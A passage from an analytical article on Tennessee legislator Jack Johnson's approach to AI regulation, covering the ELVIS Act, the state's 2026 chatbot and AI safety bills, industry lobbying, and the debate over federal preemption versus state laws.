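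Johnson also plays in a band, the Austin Brothers. He did not mention it in either statement, and there is no evidence that it influenced him. As majority leader, he would probably have received the bill even if he were not a musician.

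## What Johnson says about regulating AI, and where others disagree

Johnson made his fullest public comments on AI regulation at the 2025 Vanderbilt AI Symposium, on a panel with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, and Ben Winters, director of AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America. Maroney has worked on broader bills than the ELVIS Act, and Winters pressed harder for states to act without waiting for Congress, though *The State of State-Level AI Regulation*, Vanderbilt Law School's summary of the panel, records no open argument among them.

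### Johnson's statements

At Vanderbilt, Johnson presented the ELVIS Act as a good example of how to make a technology law. He said legislators had not "got into the room and closed the door" to solve a complicated problem by themselves. "It was brought to us by the industry," he said. This fits Waddell's account of how the bill began, although "us" could include the governor's office.

He expected states to have a role in AI policy "based on economic drivers in their communities". He said most private companies are good and do their job, and that they will be the first to identify the risks. He thought legislators should listen when companies bring them a problem and be able to act on it.

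Johnson has been harsher about technology companies in the past. "We are all very concerned, very annoyed with Big Tech and their censorship," he told a Nashville radio host in April 2021, according to The Tennessee Star Report's *Senate Majority Leader Jack Johnson Discusses the Last Few Weeks* (2021). He was talking about social media, not AI. He also worried about what the companies did with personal data, and he called Florida's efforts to hold them accountable "very innovative". But he said a state could not change the companies' federal legal protections, and that regulating them raised "prickly issues" of interstate commerce.

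In the same interview he said business groups' advice on business bills is good more often than not, because they know how a law will work in practice. He then criticised Coca-Cola and Delta for objecting to Georgia's new election law. Johnson therefore seems to respect companies' advice mainly when it concerns their own line of work.

In 2024, Johnson described AI as "very exciting" and "very scary," but the words the Nashville Scene quoted do not explain which parts of AI he meant, so they are weak evidence of his views on policy.

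Johnson does not appear to have said anything in public about AI chatbots, data centres, catastrophic AI risk, the possibility of people losing control of AI systems, or federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. AI was not among the main priorities that Focal News reported from his November 2026 interview. A University of Pittsburgh dataset classes 53 of his 9,049 social media posts from January 2020 to November 2025 as being about technology. That share is twice the median for his party.

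The best argument for Johnson's approach is that people who work with AI every day usually notice problems earlier than part-time legislators do and can explain which remedies would work. Tennessee's senators deal with thousands of bills in a term, and few can follow a technology that changes every few months. A law written with help from people in the field is also more likely to pass and less likely to cause accidental harm. And because states have different economies, Tennessee had a reason to protect singers' voices before Congress or most other states did.

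### Tennessee's AI bills in 2026

In its 2026 session, the legislature went beyond voice cloning and considered bills on chatbots. Two of the bills became assignments for the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), which studies policy questions for the state, according to TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026).

Raumesh Akbari, the Senate Democratic leader, sponsored SB 1700 with Representative Harold Love. As introduced, the bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations or persuading a child to keep secrets from trusted adults. Chatbots would have had to tell users every 30 minutes that they were not talking to a human. Users and parents could have sued over violations, and the attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 per violation.

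On 14 April the Senate replaced all of this with a study of possible AI regulation, according to LegiList's *SB 1700* (2026). One amendment required TACIR to report by 31 January 2027, and a second removed the deadline. The study became law as Public Chapter 1082, which the State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026) dates to 22 May.

The legislature also turned SB 1493, by Senator Becky Massey and Representative Mary Littleton, into a study. The bill would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI in a way that might lead it to encourage suicide or cause certain other harms. The study covers AI and child safety, and TACIR plans to approve the final report in January 2027. TACIR will begin the study from Akbari's bill only after finishing this one.

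Legislators did pass one direct restriction on AI chatbots, Public Chapter 647, which prohibits them from presenting themselves to the public as able to serve as qualified mental health professionals.

The most ambitious bill was SB 2171, by Ken Yager, then the Republican caucus chairman, and Representative Jason Zachary. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) describes two sets of duties. Developers that trained AI models with very large amounts of computing power and earned at least $500 million a year would have had to publish plans for reducing "catastrophic risks", such as mass deaths or help with making weapons of mass destruction. Chatbot providers earning at least $25 million a year would have had to publish child safety plans if their product had a million monthly users and minors were likely to use it. Both would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general.

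NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, opposed the bill before the Senate Judiciary Committee in March. In April, NetChoice sent similar objections to the Commerce and Labor Committee and its chairman, Paul Bailey, who later became Johnson's rival for speaker. FastDemocracy (2026) lists committee votes of 9 to 0 and 6 to 3, apparently from the two Senate committees, but does not show how each member voted.

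The bill reached the Senate floor on 15 April, but senators sent it back to Commerce and Labor. The House passed its own version 94 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The Senate gave that version only a first, formal consideration before the session ended a week later, and the bill died.

Johnson was not the lead sponsor of any of the three bills. SB 2171 never came to a final Senate vote, so he never had to vote on its passage. He was majority leader when his colleagues sent it back to committee, but there is no evidence that he asked for this or opposed it. The published accounts do not explain the decision.

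Legislators were also cautious about regulating data centres. Stephenson (2026), in *Tennessee bill gives data centers ability to self-power with limited regulation*, counted 60 operating or under construction in the state, 25 of them around Nashville. One of the seven bills meant to set rules for them passed. Republicans evidently did not want to campaign on AI. The session highlights on Kerry Roberts' website list dozens of new laws but no AI law.

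### Whether to wait for industry

Johnson describes good lawmaking as starting with an industry that has spotted a problem, though he never said that legislators should listen only to companies. The ELVIS Act is a favourable case for this approach because the record companies and songwriters who brought it forward were the people voice cloning threatened, were well organised, and had no cloning product to defend.

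Chatbots are different because the companies that know most about them are also the ones a law would restrict. NetChoice came to the legislature in 2026 to oppose a bill, and some of its objections deserved an answer. It argued that forcing companies to publish their safety plans could violate the First Amendment, and that lawyers suing a chatbot company could use the company's own plan as the standard it had failed to meet. Johnson values this kind of practical advice, but legislators would not have learned from it that children were coming to harm.

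Families did tell senators about harm they blamed on AI. Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), an AI-written summary of a hearing, describes Yager reminding senators of an earlier witness who blamed an AI system's encouragement for a tragedy involving their child. At Vanderbilt, Winters mentioned algorithms that help landlords set rents and AI that evaluates people for jobs or loans. A tenant or job applicant may never find out that software affected the decision, and has no trade association to bring the problem to a senator.

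Companies may also miss risks in their own products. TACIR points out that even developers do not always know how a chatbot will respond to a given prompt. But companies receive complaints and usage data that nobody else has, so Johnson is probably right that they will often see trouble first. That is a good argument for the reporting duty in SB 2171, because a legislature that relies on companies to volunteer what they know will hear about some problems late, particularly those that would cost the companies money.

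### Narrow and broad laws

Johnson's one major AI law dealt with a particular harm, and so did most of the AI laws Tennessee has passed since. Besides the chatbot restriction, the legislature set penalties in 2025 for generating deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes of real people. Johnson has not said that narrow laws like these are enough.

Maroney has taken a broader approach in Connecticut. He began working on data privacy in 2020 and helped pass a general consumer privacy law in 2022 and a law on the state government's use of AI in 2023. At the time of the panel, he was working on SB 2, which combined requirements for AI systems with AI education. He expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates over time, but for people with different skills. A law about one type of misuse would not help workers who need retraining.

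Winters argued that people often use "AI regulation" to describe bills that really concern privacy or another established subject. This helps the case for narrow laws, since a legislature can address rent-setting software in housing law and loan decisions in lending law. It also means that a state can have several AI laws without regulating most uses of AI.

The 2026 restriction bars chatbots from claiming to be therapists, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that claims to be a friend and then encourages a lonely teenager to hide from their parents. The original SB 1700 would have covered that case. The gap matters because about one in eight teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice, according to a RAND study that TACIR cites.

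SB 1700 was also seriously flawed, because it would have barred any companion chatbot "capable of" the listed behaviour, and no developer can yet guarantee that a chatbot will never behave in a particular way. Read literally, the bill might have kept minors from using companion chatbots at all. Some legislators may want that, but they should vote on it openly. Sending the bill to TACIR was therefore defensible, but removing the deadline was harder to justify, since the products will keep changing while the study is waiting behind other work.

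### States or Congress

Johnson said at Vanderbilt that states will have a role, but that remark does not settle how large a role he wants. A state could protect its musicians while leaving the safety of AI models to Congress. He could also support a federal law that replaced some of Tennessee's rules.

The case for one national rule is easiest to make for companies that build AI models. They train a model once and offer it everywhere, so one state's requirements can affect customers in every other state. In its 2026 framework for AI legislation, which NetChoice quoted in its testimony, the White House calls AI development "inherently interstate" and says states should not regulate it. The White House also asks Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens".

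President Trump had already ordered the attorney general, on 11 December 2025, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same executive order told the Commerce Department to identify laws the task force could challenge. An executive order cannot repeal Tennessee's laws by itself, but the prospect of a federal lawsuit can make legislators hesitate.

NetChoice added that companies already face different requirements in Colorado, Texas and California, and that small businesses cannot afford to keep up. This is a fair complaint about state laws as a whole but a weak one against SB 2171, whose revenue thresholds excluded small businesses.

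The order made an exception for child safety, and the two sides disagreed about whether SB 2171 qualified. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, told Tennessee's AI advisory council that the bill did, because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not dictate how to build a model. NetChoice thought the bill's duties on model developers fell well outside the exception, and that the White House wanted to leave states only their general laws on matters such as fraud and child exploitation.

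The White House influenced the bill without going to court. Doris said the White House had reviewed the text and the sponsors had incorporated its comments, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). The amendments tightened the definition of catastrophic risk and let companies publish summaries of their safety practices instead of full internal disclosures, though it is unclear which changes came from the White House. The bill also let state officials accept compliance with a comparable federal incident-reporting standard, if Congress passed one.

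Winters doubted that Congress would do so soon. At Vanderbilt he pointed out that it had failed for 30 years to pass a comprehensive privacy law, and he expected the same if states paused their AI laws for a promised federal one. Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, but TACIR had written in June that the federal government had passed no significant AI legislation. Until it does, Winters has the better argument, because blocking state laws before there is a federal one would leave people with less protection, even though a single rule might be sensible.

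Marsha Blackburn, the governor-elect, has argued both for letting states regulate AI and for a national rule. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Blackburn wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* that states could then keep protecting their citizens from AI's harms. By March 2026 she had drafted a federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, to create what she called "one rulebook for AI". In *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*, Mitchell (2026) contrasted her plan, which has strict protections for children, with a rival push to override state laws with minimal safeguards. Her two positions are compatible if she objects to removing state protections without replacing them with strong federal ones.

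The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) lists the RIAA and the Nashville Songwriters Association, which both backed the ELVIS Act, among the draft's supporters. The RIAA praised the draft as a "national rulebook" that would protect all Americans from voice clones. If Johnson follows his own advice to listen to industry, he could therefore support a federal law, even one that overrode part of his own.

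Blackburn's draft also covers dangers that Johnson has not discussed. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, said it would collect data on incidents including "loss-of-control scenarios". Yager's bill had also addressed catastrophic risk, so two Republicans who have worked closely with Johnson have put the subject into legislation. Johnson's approach offers little guidance on it, because no industry can report damage from a disaster that has not happened, and AI developers are the companies best placed to see one coming.
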